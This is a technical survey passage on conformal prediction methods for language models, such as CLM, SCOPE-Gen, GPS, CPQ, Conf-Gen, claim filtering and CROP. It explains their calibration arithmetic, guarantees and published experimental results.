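Take 200 calibration prompts, a permitted miss rate of 20% and a failure probability of 5%. A procedure exactly at the limit would miss 40 times on average. It would miss 30 times or fewer with a probability of about 4.3%, and 31 times or fewer with a probability of about 6%. A single combination therefore qualifies with at most 30 observed misses. To show that the true miss rate is below 20%, the user has to observe 15%. (The calculation assumes that the calibration prompts are independent draws, which is slightly stronger than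 exchangeability.)

#### Testing many combinations

If a researcher tests many combinations, a bad one may qualify by luck. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 combinations, each would need a p-value of at most 0.25%, which lowers the number of allowed misses from 30 to 24. Trying ten values for each of CLM's three thresholds would make 1,000 combinations and lower the p-value limit to 0.005%.

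Fixed sequence testing avoids this penalty. The researcher orders the combinations, most promising first, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept a bad combination only if it accepts the first bad one in the order, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The order must not depend on the data used for the tests, so Quach and colleagues use some of the calibration prompts to find and order promising combinations, and the rest to test them.

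The guarantee covers all the qualifying combinations at once, so the researcher can pick any of them, even by reusing the same data. Quach and colleagues pick the one with the lowest average of two quantities, the size of the set and the share of draws made after the first correct answer.

#### A guarantee with two levels

With the same 200 prompts and a 20% error rate, ordinary conformal prediction would allow up to 39 misses, because (39 + 1)/201 is just below 0.2. But its 80% coverage is an average over calibration sets, and coverage from a single calibration set falls below 80% nearly half the time.

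For that single calibration, Learn then Test guarantees with at least 95% probability over the draw of the calibration prompts that the true coverage of the chosen settings is at least 80%. This requires the stricter limit of 30 misses. The two guarantees are hard to compare directly. In the worst case, the remaining 5% of calibrations would produce sets that always miss, and the average miss rate could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%.

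### What CLM achieved, and when it returned nothing

Quach and colleagues tested CLM on trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, on news summaries with a fine-tuned T5-XL, and on chest X-ray reports with a small model built on GPT-2. These models are several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the method.

Over 100 trials per task, the average miss rate was often close to the permitted rate and never above it. On the trivia questions, stopping by the best quality or by the sum of the qualities more than halved the average set size across the range of targets, compared with drawing the same number of answers for every prompt. On the longer texts, a fixed number of draws gave sets of comparable size, but stopping by the best quality wasted far fewer draws.

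Sometimes no combination of thresholds qualifies. CLM then returns "null", and the user has to give up on the task or accept a trivial answer such as "any text". Quach and colleagues describe the method as useful for target miss rates between that of the model's first answer and that of its first 20 answers together. A user who accepts the higher rate doesn't need a set, and no setting can improve on the lower one.

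In practice, the method fails before it reaches that limit. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) ran CLM with GPT-4o-mini on the competition problems in MATH. The model produced a correct answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time, so a miss rate of 15% was possible in principle. But CLM returned null in every trial when the permitted rate was below 20%, and in some trials until it reached 25%. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute this to the filters, which sometimes discard correct answers. The test's safety margin must also contribute, as in the example where a permitted miss rate of 20% meant an observed rate of 15%.

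CLM's refusal is all or nothing. If no setting qualifies, it refuses every prompt, including the easy ones.

### SCOPE-Gen: fewer answers to check

Calibration also takes labour because CLM draws its full budget of samples for every calibration prompt, and a person or program has to judge the answers. For 600 X-rays with 20 reports each, that means 12,000 judgments, a heavy workload for radiologists.

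*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) reduces this number with a method called SCOPE-Gen. It applies the same components as CLM, but one after the other. It draws answers until it reaches a stopping threshold, then removes near-duplicates, and then removes poor answers. Within each step, a looser threshold only adds answers, so ordinary conformal prediction can set each threshold separately.

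The final set contains a correct answer if the first step draws one and neither filter removes the last one. The coverage is therefore a product:

coverage = P(a correct answer is drawn) × P(one survives the first filter) × P(one survives the second filter)

Each of the last two probabilities is conditional on the previous step succeeding. For 90% coverage overall, the target for each of the three steps could be about 96.6%, since 0.966³ is about 0.90.

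The order of the checks reduces the amount of grading. Calibrating the first step requires only the number of draws needed to reach the first correct answer, so the grader can ignore every later draw. The filters bring answers back one at a time, so the grader can again stop at the first correct one.

Kladny and colleagues compared the methods with 600 calibration prompts and a permitted miss rate of 30%. They used CLM's three tasks and a fourth in which a model has to restore a missing atom to a drug-like molecule. The table shows averages over 300 repetitions.

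| Task | Checks per prompt, CLM | Checks per prompt, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, CLM | Set size, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Molecules | 19.3 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 9.4 |

On the X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen needed 21% of CLM's checks, about 2,500 instead of 12,000. Simply halving CLM's budget to ten draws doesn't work as a substitute. It left CLM without a valid setting in 82% of the calibrations on that task, compared with 24% at the full budget and 20% for SCOPE-Gen. (All the checks in these experiments were automatic, so the savings in expert time are hypothetical.)

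SCOPE-Gen's smaller sets are a less clear advantage. SCOPE-Gen gives the ordinary average guarantee, while CLM gives a two-level one. To compare the two, Kladny and colleagues required CLM's two error rates to combine to 30% in the worst case, by the same arithmetic that gave 24% above. With a 5% failure probability, for example, CLM would have to keep its miss rate below about 26% instead of 30%. Part of the difference in set size therefore probably reflects CLM's stronger guarantee. In some tests that scored a set by its best answer, CLM produced the smaller sets.

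SCOPE-Gen also has to split the calibration prompts among its three steps. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the thresholds more variable and the sets larger than if each step used all the data.

### Generative Prediction Sets: predicting the number of draws

Shahrokhi and colleagues go further and calibrate only the number of draws. Their method, Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), sets how many answers to draw before drawing any.

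If each draw were correct with a known probability f, independently of the others, the number of draws needed for a miss rate of α would be ln α / ln(1 − f), rounded up. GPS trains a small model to predict f from the prompt. The prediction will often be wrong, so GPS uses conformal prediction to correct for the error. For each calibration prompt, it records how many draws beyond the formula's number it took to get a correct answer, or zero if the formula's number was enough. The usual conformal threshold on these excesses is then added to the formula's number as a safety margin for every new prompt.

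Suppose α is 10%, the safety margin turns out to be 3, and the budget is 25 draws:

| Predicted chance per draw | Draws by the formula | With the margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | draw 7 answers |
| 0.3 | 7 | 10 | draw 10 answers |
| 0.05 | 45 | 48 | abstain |

A calibration prompt with no correct answer in 25 draws counts as needing 26. If the predictor rates such prompts as hard, their excess is zero and they don't raise the margin. If it gives every prompt the same high chance of a correct answer, they do raise the margin, and with enough of them GPS abstains on every prompt.

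GPS can therefore abstain on hard prompts and answer the rest. Abstaining is treated as returning the set of all possible texts, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. To measure the benefit to users, Shahrokhi and colleagues also report how often GPS both answers and includes a correct answer. With a target near 90%, the better version of GPS did so for at least 45% of prompts on MATH, GSM8K and TriviaQA. For this comparison, they adjusted GPS's target to match CLM's two-level guarantee.

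GPS generally needed fewer draws than CLM, most clearly on MATH. The exception was a narrow range of targets where CLM was only just starting to find valid settings, and there CLM drew less but abstained more. When neither method abstained much, their sets were about the same size, even though GPS returns all the distinct answers without inspecting them. GPS can also request all the answers to a prompt in one batch, which is faster on modern hardware than drawing them one by one.

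The cost is a separate set of training prompts, each with many graded answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 150 such prompts were available, and the version of GPS that reads a model's internal state lost its advantage over the one that uses only the prompt's probability. (GPT-4o-mini doesn't reveal its internal state, so the researchers used that of Phi-2, a much smaller model. It is a little surprising that this works at all.)

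### CPQ: a label for everything else

GPS uses no sampled answers when it sets its decision for a prompt, though those answers also indicate whether more sampling would help. If ten draws all give the same answer, an eleventh is unlikely to add a new one, but if all ten differ, there are probably many more answers to find.

Noorani and colleagues use this information in a method called Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ). For each prompt, they add an artificial answer, "everything else", to the candidates to represent all the texts that the model hasn't produced. A set such as {Antwerp, Madrid, everything else} always covers the truth, as the full list of options does in a multiple-choice exam, so CPQ can meet any coverage target. A set that includes "everything else" gives the user almost no information, so the aim is to include it as rarely as possible.

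The label has to appear in some sets when the target is above the coverage ceiling. In the earlier example, 25% of prompts have no correct candidate and the target is 90%. A method that used the label only on prompts that need it would have to include it in 15% of sets. If it chose prompts at random and returned every candidate for the rest, it would have to include the label in 60% of sets, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90. How close a method gets to 15% depends on how well it can identify the prompts with no correct candidate.

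#### Estimating what the model hasn't produced

CPQ's signal is the missing mass, the total probability of the answers the model could give but hasn't yet given. The Good–Turing estimate of this mass is N₁/t, where t is the number of draws and N₁ is the number of different answers that have appeared exactly once. If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet.

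Noorani and colleagues derive a companion formula for how much one more draw changes the missing mass. The change is −2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice.

Both formulas come from calculating expected values. An answer with probability p is still unseen after t draws with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ᵗ over all answers. The expected value of N₁, the number of answers seen exactly once, is the sum of t × p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. This is about t times the expected missing mass, so N₁/t estimates the missing mass. One more draw lowers the expected missing mass by the sum of p²(1 − p)ᵗ. The expected value of N₂, the number of answers seen exactly twice, is the sum of (t(t − 1)/2) × p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻², so 2N₂/t² estimates the reduction.

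Suppose ten draws fall into four semantic clusters with 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers. Two clusters appeared once and one appeared twice, so N₁ = 2 and N₂ = 1. The estimated missing mass, or probability of unseen clusters, is 2/10 = 0.2, and an eleventh draw should reduce it by about 2/100 = 0.02, to about 0.18.

CPQ keeps drawing answers until the expected gain from another draw falls below a threshold. It sets this threshold on some of the calibration prompts so that the average number of draws stays within a budget. Prompts that keep producing new answers get more draws. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy at first. For example, if the first three answers are all different, the formula gives an expected gain of zero because no answer has appeared twice, even though the next answer will probably be new.

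#### Building the set

After sampling, CPQ gives each cluster a nonconformity score of one minus its estimated probability. The label "everything else" gets a score of two minus the missing mass. This score is at least 1, so the label enters a set only when the threshold is high enough to include every sampled cluster. In the example, the label's score is 1.8.

Calibration then works as in classification. Each calibration prompt gets the score of the cluster that contains the right answer, or the score of the label if no cluster does. The usual threshold guarantees that at least 90% of new sets contain either the right answer or the label.

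Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with CLM and SCOPE-Gen on GSM8K and on two sets of reasoning questions, one about geometric shapes and one about dates. Neither baseline has such a label, so the researchers added it to both. They also matched CPQ's average number of draws to the baselines'. The table shows how often each method's sets contained the label.

| Task | Target coverage | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
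|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On GSM8K, five out of six CPQ sets were definite, and coverage was 95%. The differences between methods are large, but each task had only 250 or 300 prompts, half of them used for calibration, and the share of definite sets varied a lot between random splits. On GSM8K, its standard deviation was 14 points for CPQ and 26 for SCOPE-Gen. The baselines, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, also weren't designed for this task and have no mechanism for deciding which prompts should get the label.

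### Does unseen probability reveal a missing answer?

The missing mass estimates how likely the model is to give a new answer, but the user wants to know whether the correct answer is still missing. Noorani and colleagues derive their rules for an ideal case in which the model gives each answer with a probability equal to the chance that the answer is correct. The coverage guarantee doesn't need this assumption, but the label's usefulness depends on it.

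Two of Azizi's questions from the previous section show how the signal can fail. For the museum question, the model gave only two different answers, both wrong, and gave each many times. No answer appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the correct answer never appeared. For the film question, which the model got right, two wrong names appeared once each in 50 answers, so the estimate is higher, at 2/50 = 0.04.

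A model that is confidently wrong repeats itself, and repetition is what the Good–Turing estimate takes as a sign that little is missing.

Azizi tested how well different signals identify questions whose reference answer is missing from the samples, using 29 combinations of model and dataset and 50 answers per question. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Disagreement among the answers to one wording of the question reached 0.70, and a learned detector reached 0.78.

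| Rule for adding the label | Sets with the label | Share of those that needed it | Coverage, counting the label as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 46% | 57% | 92% |
| Disagreement within a wording | 51% | 48% | 92% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 88% | 37% | 99% |
| CPQ's calibration rule | 85% | 38% | 99% |

The target was 90%, so the last two rules were far more cautious than necessary. CPQ's scoring may be the reason. A calibration prompt with a missing mass of zero, like the museum question, gets a score of 2, the highest possible. If more than 10% of the calibration prompts score 2, the threshold rises to 2 and every new set gets the label.

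The comparison isn't a full test of CPQ. Azizi used only CPQ's calibration rule, with a fixed 50 draws for every question, and the best detector was Azizi's own. The questions also asked for facts, which a model either has learned or hasn't, while Noorani and colleagues tested reasoning problems, where a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. The missing mass is probably a better signal for reasoning than for factual questions, where its AUROC of 0.55 is little better than chance.

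### Conf-Gen: one threshold again

CLM and SCOPE-Gen calibrate three thresholds, which requires statistical corrections or splitting the data. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) returns to a single threshold. It extends conformal risk control, which bounds an average loss, to procedures that generate text, images or actions.

The user supplies a rule that turns a sequence of generated answers into an output. The rule has one threshold, and raising it makes the output more cautious. The user also grades the outputs on n calibration prompts. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the average grade is at least (n + 1)/n times the target. With 200 prompts and an 80% target, at least 161 outputs must be correct, which allows the same 39 misses as ordinary conformal prediction. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

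Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' method and Quach and colleagues' method both met their targets on TriviaQA with the same LLaMA-13B model. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues got shorter answer lists at most targets, and therefore needed fewer draws. Their rule stops sampling when the best answer's quality passes the threshold, then removes exact duplicates.

#### Weaker assumptions

Conformal risk control requires that raising the threshold never makes the output worse on any example, while Conf-Gen requires this only on average, given the threshold that calibration produces. Suppose a system tries a series of increasingly capable models and returns the first answer whose confidence passes the threshold. Raising the threshold sends more questions to stronger models. A stronger model sometimes gets a question wrong that a weaker one got right, which violates the requirement of conformal risk control,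 but the answers should improve on average.

Conf-Gen also relaxes other restrictions. The output can be a set, a single answer or an ordered sequence, and the theorem requires a weaker form of continuity. A person can do the grading, because each prompt has only a limited number of possible outputs to judge. Prompts must still be exchangeable, and the most cautious setting must always reach the target. Conf-Gen can meet the second condition by letting the system abstain, which serves the same purpose as "everything else" in CPQ.

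The weaker condition is harder to check. It holds automatically when each higher threshold only adds answers to a set. When the output is a single answer, whether the condition holds depends on how the answers are produced, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that it is plausible but don't prove it. The condition can also fail. In a test with a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, they avoided calibrating the correctness of the vote because adding trees doesn't reliably improve it, even on average.

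#### Clarifying questions

In one test on ClariQ, a dataset of ambiguous requests and clarifications, they calibrate how many questions a chatbot should ask before it answers. At each step, a language model rates how ambiguous the request still is, and the chatbot either answers or asks for another detail. The conversation counts as a success if the request is unambiguous by the time the chatbot answers.

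The success rate followed the target. Higher targets required more questions, but the chatbot didn't simply ask as many as it could. The guarantee covers whether the chatbot has asked enough questions, not whether its answer is right.

#### Web agents

In another test, the answer is a sequence of actions on the web. The tasks come from WebVoyager and include finding a research paper and reserving a hotel room. The agent makes several independent attempts, and a language model estimates how fully each one has completed the task. The system stops when an estimate passes the calibrated threshold. A language model also makes the final judgment of success, so its errors affect the guarantee.

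A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. Calibrated stopping could guarantee a success rate above 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more attempts. These gains are modest, since two attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time if every task had a 60% chance on each attempt. The agent therefore probably fails repeatedly on the same tasks.

The procedure also guarantees only that one of the attempts works. An extra wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, but an extra attempt at booking a hotel can cost money. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose which plan, if any, to carry out.

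## What can be guaranteed about a long answer that is partly right?

Most of the methods so far grade a whole answer as correct or incorrect. This works for a short answer such as "Canberra", but a biography or a medical report makes many claims, and a single error can make the whole answer count as incorrect. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

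A set of several such answers may include one without errors, but the reader has to read several long reports to find it. Quach and colleagues also have a way to identify the reliable parts of the reports in a CLM set. Claim filtering returns one shortened answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove the least certain claims from an answer until the rest meets a calibrated standard. With a target error rate of 10%, at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claims. This is a stronger guarantee than 90% of the claims being true.

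### How claim filtering works

A language model splits the answer into short claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. One way to score a claim is to ask the model the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers contain the claim. The program removes every claim with a score at or below a threshold, and a language model combines the remaining claims into a text.

To calibrate the threshold, people label each claim in the calibration answers as true or false. The score of a calibration answer is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims, which is the confidence of its most confident false claim. Here is an answer with five claims:

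| Claim | Confidence | Label | Above 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | true | yes |
| B | 0.90 | true | yes |
| C | 0.70 | false | no |
| D | 0.60 | true | no |
| E | 0.30 | false | no |

As a calibration answer, the answer in the table has a score of 0.70. With 19 calibration answers and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as in ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose this is 0.85. If the answer in the table is a new one, the filter keeps A and B but removes D, which is true. This loss comes from the scoring rule, which ranked the false claim C above D, so any threshold low enough to keep D would also keep C.

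A new answer has no false claims left exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, so the usual ranking argument gives this a probability of 18/20.

Real scores can lie close together. In one example from *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies claim filtering to descriptions of images, a model made six claims about a photograph of baseball players. The four true claims scored between 0.947 and 0.972, and the two false ones scored 0.619 and 0.882. The threshold of 0.940 separated them correctly, but the lowest-scoring true claim was only 0.007 above it.

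People need to label each claim only once, instead of labeling every possible shortened answer. This shortcut assumes that joining the claims into a text doesn't add or remove any content. Because a language model joins them, Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can check.

### A shortened answer as a prediction set

Claim filtering returns one text, and it isn't obvious what this has to do with prediction sets. The connection is entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Mohri and Hashimoto let each text y stand for the set of all statements that entail it:

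E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

The answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for the set of all answers that support it, including "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". If the last of these is the reference answer, it is in the set, so the original answer is correct. The set contains the reference exactly when the reference supports the answer, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the answer.

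A single sentence can therefore describe a set too large to list, much as two endpoints describe an interval.

Removing a claim from an answer enlarges the set of statements that entail what remains. Every statement that entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky and was the 16th president" also entails "Lincoln was the 16th president", but many statements entail only the second. Raising the threshold removes more claims, so each set contains the one before it. Mohri and Hashimoto's upper limit on coverage, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), requires this nesting, but their lower limit, 1 − α, does not.

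If the threshold is high enough, the filter removes every claim. The empty answer that remains contains nothing false. Every possible statement entails it, so its set contains them all, just as the full list of options on an exam contains every possible answer. Claim filtering can therefore meet any target, even if every answer the model writes contains a mistake, and it isn't subject to the coverage ceiling that limits sampling methods. However, the user may get an empty answer.

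A user could ask for less, for example that at least 75% of the remaining claims be true. In the table, removing E leaves three true claims out of four, which is enough, but removing D as well leaves two out of three, which isn't. A stricter filter can lower the share of true claims, so the calibration score has to be the lowest threshold that meets the standard along with every stricter one. Here that is again 0.70. Mohri and Hashimoto found that relaxing the standard in this way gained little in practice.

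### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 prompts each from MATH, FActScore (which asks for biographies), and Natural Questions (which contains real Google searches). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in the labels of paid crowd workers. They counted any claim they couldn't verify as false.

On the biographies, only about 25% of GPT-4's answers had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. On Natural Questions and MATH, GPT-4 started at about 75%, and filtering added about 15 percentage points. It removed about a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions and a tenth on MATH. Average factuality over 1,000 random splits was close to the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points because each calibration used only 25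 answers.

At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the filter didn't work mainly by removing whole answers in the hard cases. In one case, GPT-4 had listed several people called John Estes, and the filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. That answer is correct, but someone looking for another John Estes would not learn from it that there are others.

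### When claims depend on one another

Scoring claims one by one is reasonable for a biography, where a person's birthplace doesn't depend on their job. But a step in a calculation may make no sense without the steps before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about points on a straight line. Step 2 of the model's solution works out a formula for the slope, and step 3 sets this formula equal to the slope from step 1. Claim filtering removed the mistakes later in the solution, but it also removed step 2. Every remaining step was true, but step 3 referred to the missing formula.

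A stricter proposed standard, called coherent factuality, requires that each claim in a series can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

To meet this standard, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. For any threshold, the program removes the claims that score worse than it, and then every claim that relies on a removed one. An answer with m claims has at most m + 1 shortened versions, including the empty one. The score of a calibration answer is the lowest threshold at and above which every version is true and coherent. The rest of the procedure is the same as before.

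Suppose claim B in the earlier table relies on claim D. A threshold of 0.85 removes D, so B must be removed too, and only A remains. But the graph can also improve the scores. One of Rubin-Toles and colleagues' scoring rules averages a claim's own score with the median score of the claims that follow from it. Claim D would then score (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75, which is higher than the false claim C's score. A threshold of 0.72 would keep all three true claims and remove C, which no threshold could do with the original scores.

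The guarantee holds even with a bad graph, provided that people judge the shortened solutions directly during calibration. Judging every version takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labels that take less. Annotators judged each claim on the assumption that the claims it relies on were true, and the researchers then used the graph to infer which shortened solutions were correct. On MATH, thresholds set with these labels still met their targets when people judged the full solutions.

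On GPT-4's answers to the MATH problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. Ordinary claim filtering missed its targets when judged by this stricter standard. At the 90% target, though, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering, so more than a third of the outputs counted as successes were fragments that didn't solve the problem.

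The fragments can still be a useful starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The original solutions had an error rate of 28%. Completing coherent fragments from the 90% target reduced this to 11%, compared with 17% for fragments from ordinary filtering.

The graphs are the weak point. GPT-4o did poorly at drawing them for long solutions with many claims, and for biographies it produced nonsensical graphs, including some in which claims relied on each other in a circle. Whether a claim counts as deducible also depends on the reader, since a mathematician needs fewer steps spelled out than a schoolchild.

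### Keeping the opening steps

For step-by-step reasoning, a simpler rule that needs no graph is to cut the solution off at the first doubtful step. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, call their version CROP. A separate model gives each step a risk score, and CROP returns the longest run of opening steps whose scores are all at or below a threshold. Raising the threshold can add steps but never remove them, so a wrong step stays in once it is included. Conformal risk control therefore applies directly, and the probability that the returned steps contain an error is at most α.

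In one example, James has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model left out the loss and gave the total as 104 instead of 96. This step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two correct steps before it. The final answer, 31%, had a risk score of 0.000, presumably because it followed correctly from the wrong total. A filter that scored each step separately would have kept this wrong answer. Given the two correct steps, another model reached the right answer of 33%.

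Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that keeps either the whole solution or none of it, with a 5% error rate for both. On arithmetic problems, CROP kept 97.2% of steps and the other method kept 95.8%. On the word problems in GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% and the other method kept 77.9%. These gains are small, and the second is within the margin of error. CROP also stopped closer to the first real error on both datasets.

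Four models then tried to finish the problems. Starting from CROP's steps gave better answers than the best of three alternatives (the question alone, the full solution, and the all-or-nothing method) in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, with gains of about 1 to 5.5 points. In the other three combinations, it was about a point worse. When CROP had let a wrong step through, the models did 20 points worse than with the question alone. The guarantee limits how often a wrong step gets through, but it does not cover the final answer that another model builds on the certified steps.

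If CROP mistakes a good step near the beginning for a bad one, it discards the rest of the solution. So a risk score that is better overall at telling good steps from bad ones doesn't always let CROP keep longer runs of steps. On GSM8K, CROP returned no steps for 6.4% of the solutions.

### Choosing a whole answer instead of editing one

Filtering and cutting both repair an answer after the model has written it. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave each answer intact and calibrate which answers the system may return. They sample 20 answers and score each claim assuming the earlier ones are correct. An answer's score is the product of its claims' scores, so an answer with 20 claims scored at 0.98 each gets 0.67. The system then picks at random among the answers that reach the threshold, with some chance of saying "I don't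 know" instead.

The default weight for "I don't know" is 10%, and the 20 answers share the other 90% equally. Suppose five answers pass and one of them contains an error. The passing answers have a combined weight of 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225, and adding the 0.1 for "I don't know" gives 0.325. The system therefore abstains with probability 0.1/0.325, or 31%, and returns the wrong answer with probability 0.045/0.325, or 14%. If no answer passes, it always abstains. Abstaining counts as correct, so it is always a safe option, like the empty answer.

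A stricter threshold can raise the error probability for a prompt by eliminating a correct answer while a wrong one survives, so the error probability isn't monotone. Emmenegger and colleagues restore the guarantee with the correction for non-monotone losses from conformal risk control. In their tests, this correction made the method only slightly more cautious than necessary.

The tests used Llama-3.3-70B. On MATH, claim filtering very often left solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, because a solution with a missing step often no longer leads to an answer. When the new method gave an answer, it was more often complete, and increasingly so at higher targets. On biographies, the model that judged usefulness rated a heavily edited answer above a refusal, so claim filtering did better once refusals counted. The biographies that the new method returned were also slightly more likely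 to contain errors. Whole answers therefore seem better for mathematics, while the better choice for biographies depends on how useful a partial answer is to the user.

### How much content survives

An empty answer counts as a success for claim filtering. If 90% of answers are empty and half of the rest contain a false claim, the success rate is still 95%.

Something similar happened in a test by Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their system looks up documents before answering and uses what it finds to search again, up to three times. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, half of them for calibration, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. HotpotQA questions require combining several documents.

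| Model | Dataset | Claims kept, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Answers not empty, 95% target | Non-empty answers without an unsupported claim, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 32% | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 41% | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 41% | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 28% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
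| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 20% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 60% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

All six combinations of model and dataset met the 95% target on average. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the success rate was 96%, but this counted empty answers as successes. Nine out of ten answers were empty, and 28% of the others contained an unsupported claim. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported across the six combinations. A non-empty answer from GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions was therefore no more likely to be fully supported after filtering than an unfiltered answer from the best combination.

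The small calibration set partly explains this. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, which is the highest score. A single false claim with very high confidence can then remove every claim from most new answers. The scoring rule probably contributes too. It measures how similar a claim is to a retrieved document and how similar that document is to the question, and a false claim can easily be similar to a relevant document.

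In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) always gave the model a document containing the answer or the material needed to find it. This removed one source of difficulty, but strict targets still produced many empty or uninformative answers. The researchers propose measuring the share of filtered answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question. To separate the filter's mistakes from the model's, they also compute this share only for answers that contained enough correct information before filtering.

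A larger scoring model didn't reliably help. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim matched or outperformed language models as a scorer, using less than a hundredth of the computing power.

Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. The more they replaced, the further factuality fell below its target. Adding falsehoods to the calibration answers in the same proportion brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. The scorers did not distinguish these falsehoods from true claims, so removing them required removing nearly all the claims.

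### Errors in splitting and labelling claims

The program that splits an answer into claims can also make mistakes. Two of the researchers behind *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer and 97% made sense on their own, but the program had missed three others. *VetScore* (2026), which grades answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor.

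A small model trained to extract claims from medical answers did worse. In a check of 50 answers for *MedRAGChecker* (2026), the model split single facts into several claims in 12 and merged separate facts in 8. In about 6% of cases, it added a claim that wasn't in the answer.

Errors in dividing an answer into claims affect filtering in different ways. Splitting one fact in two changes the share of claims kept but not whether the answer contains an error. If "ibuprofen is a painkiller" is merged with a false statement about its dose, the filter has to keep or remove both. An invented claim is more serious because it could end up in the final text, but the guarantee accounts for such claims if people label them like any others during calibration.

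Wrong labels are a bigger threat. As with whole answers, a judge that accepts false claims during calibration makes the threshold too lenient. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's labels with people's on 200 claims from biographies. People found 28 unsupported claims, and GPT-5.1 caught 19 of them. Suppose every failed answer contains exactly one false claim and the judge misses false claims at this rate, regardless of their content. A measured failure rate of 10% would then correspond to a true rate of 10%/(19/28), or about 15%.

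People don't always agree on the labels either. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies, and the students agreed on 73% of them. GPT-5-nano agreed with each student slightly more often, on 76.5% and 77% of the claims. If disagreements were independent across claims, the two students would agree on every claim in a five-claim answer only about 21% of the time.

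Splitting an answer into claims is therefore useful only if someone can judge the claims reliably. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that, in ordinary fact-checking, breaking a statement into parts helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label, but could make verification worse when the labels were noisy and the evidence was less specific.

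### What the answer leaves out

A medical summary can be true in every sentence and still omit the patient's allergy. Claim filtering makes such omissions more likely, because it only removes text.

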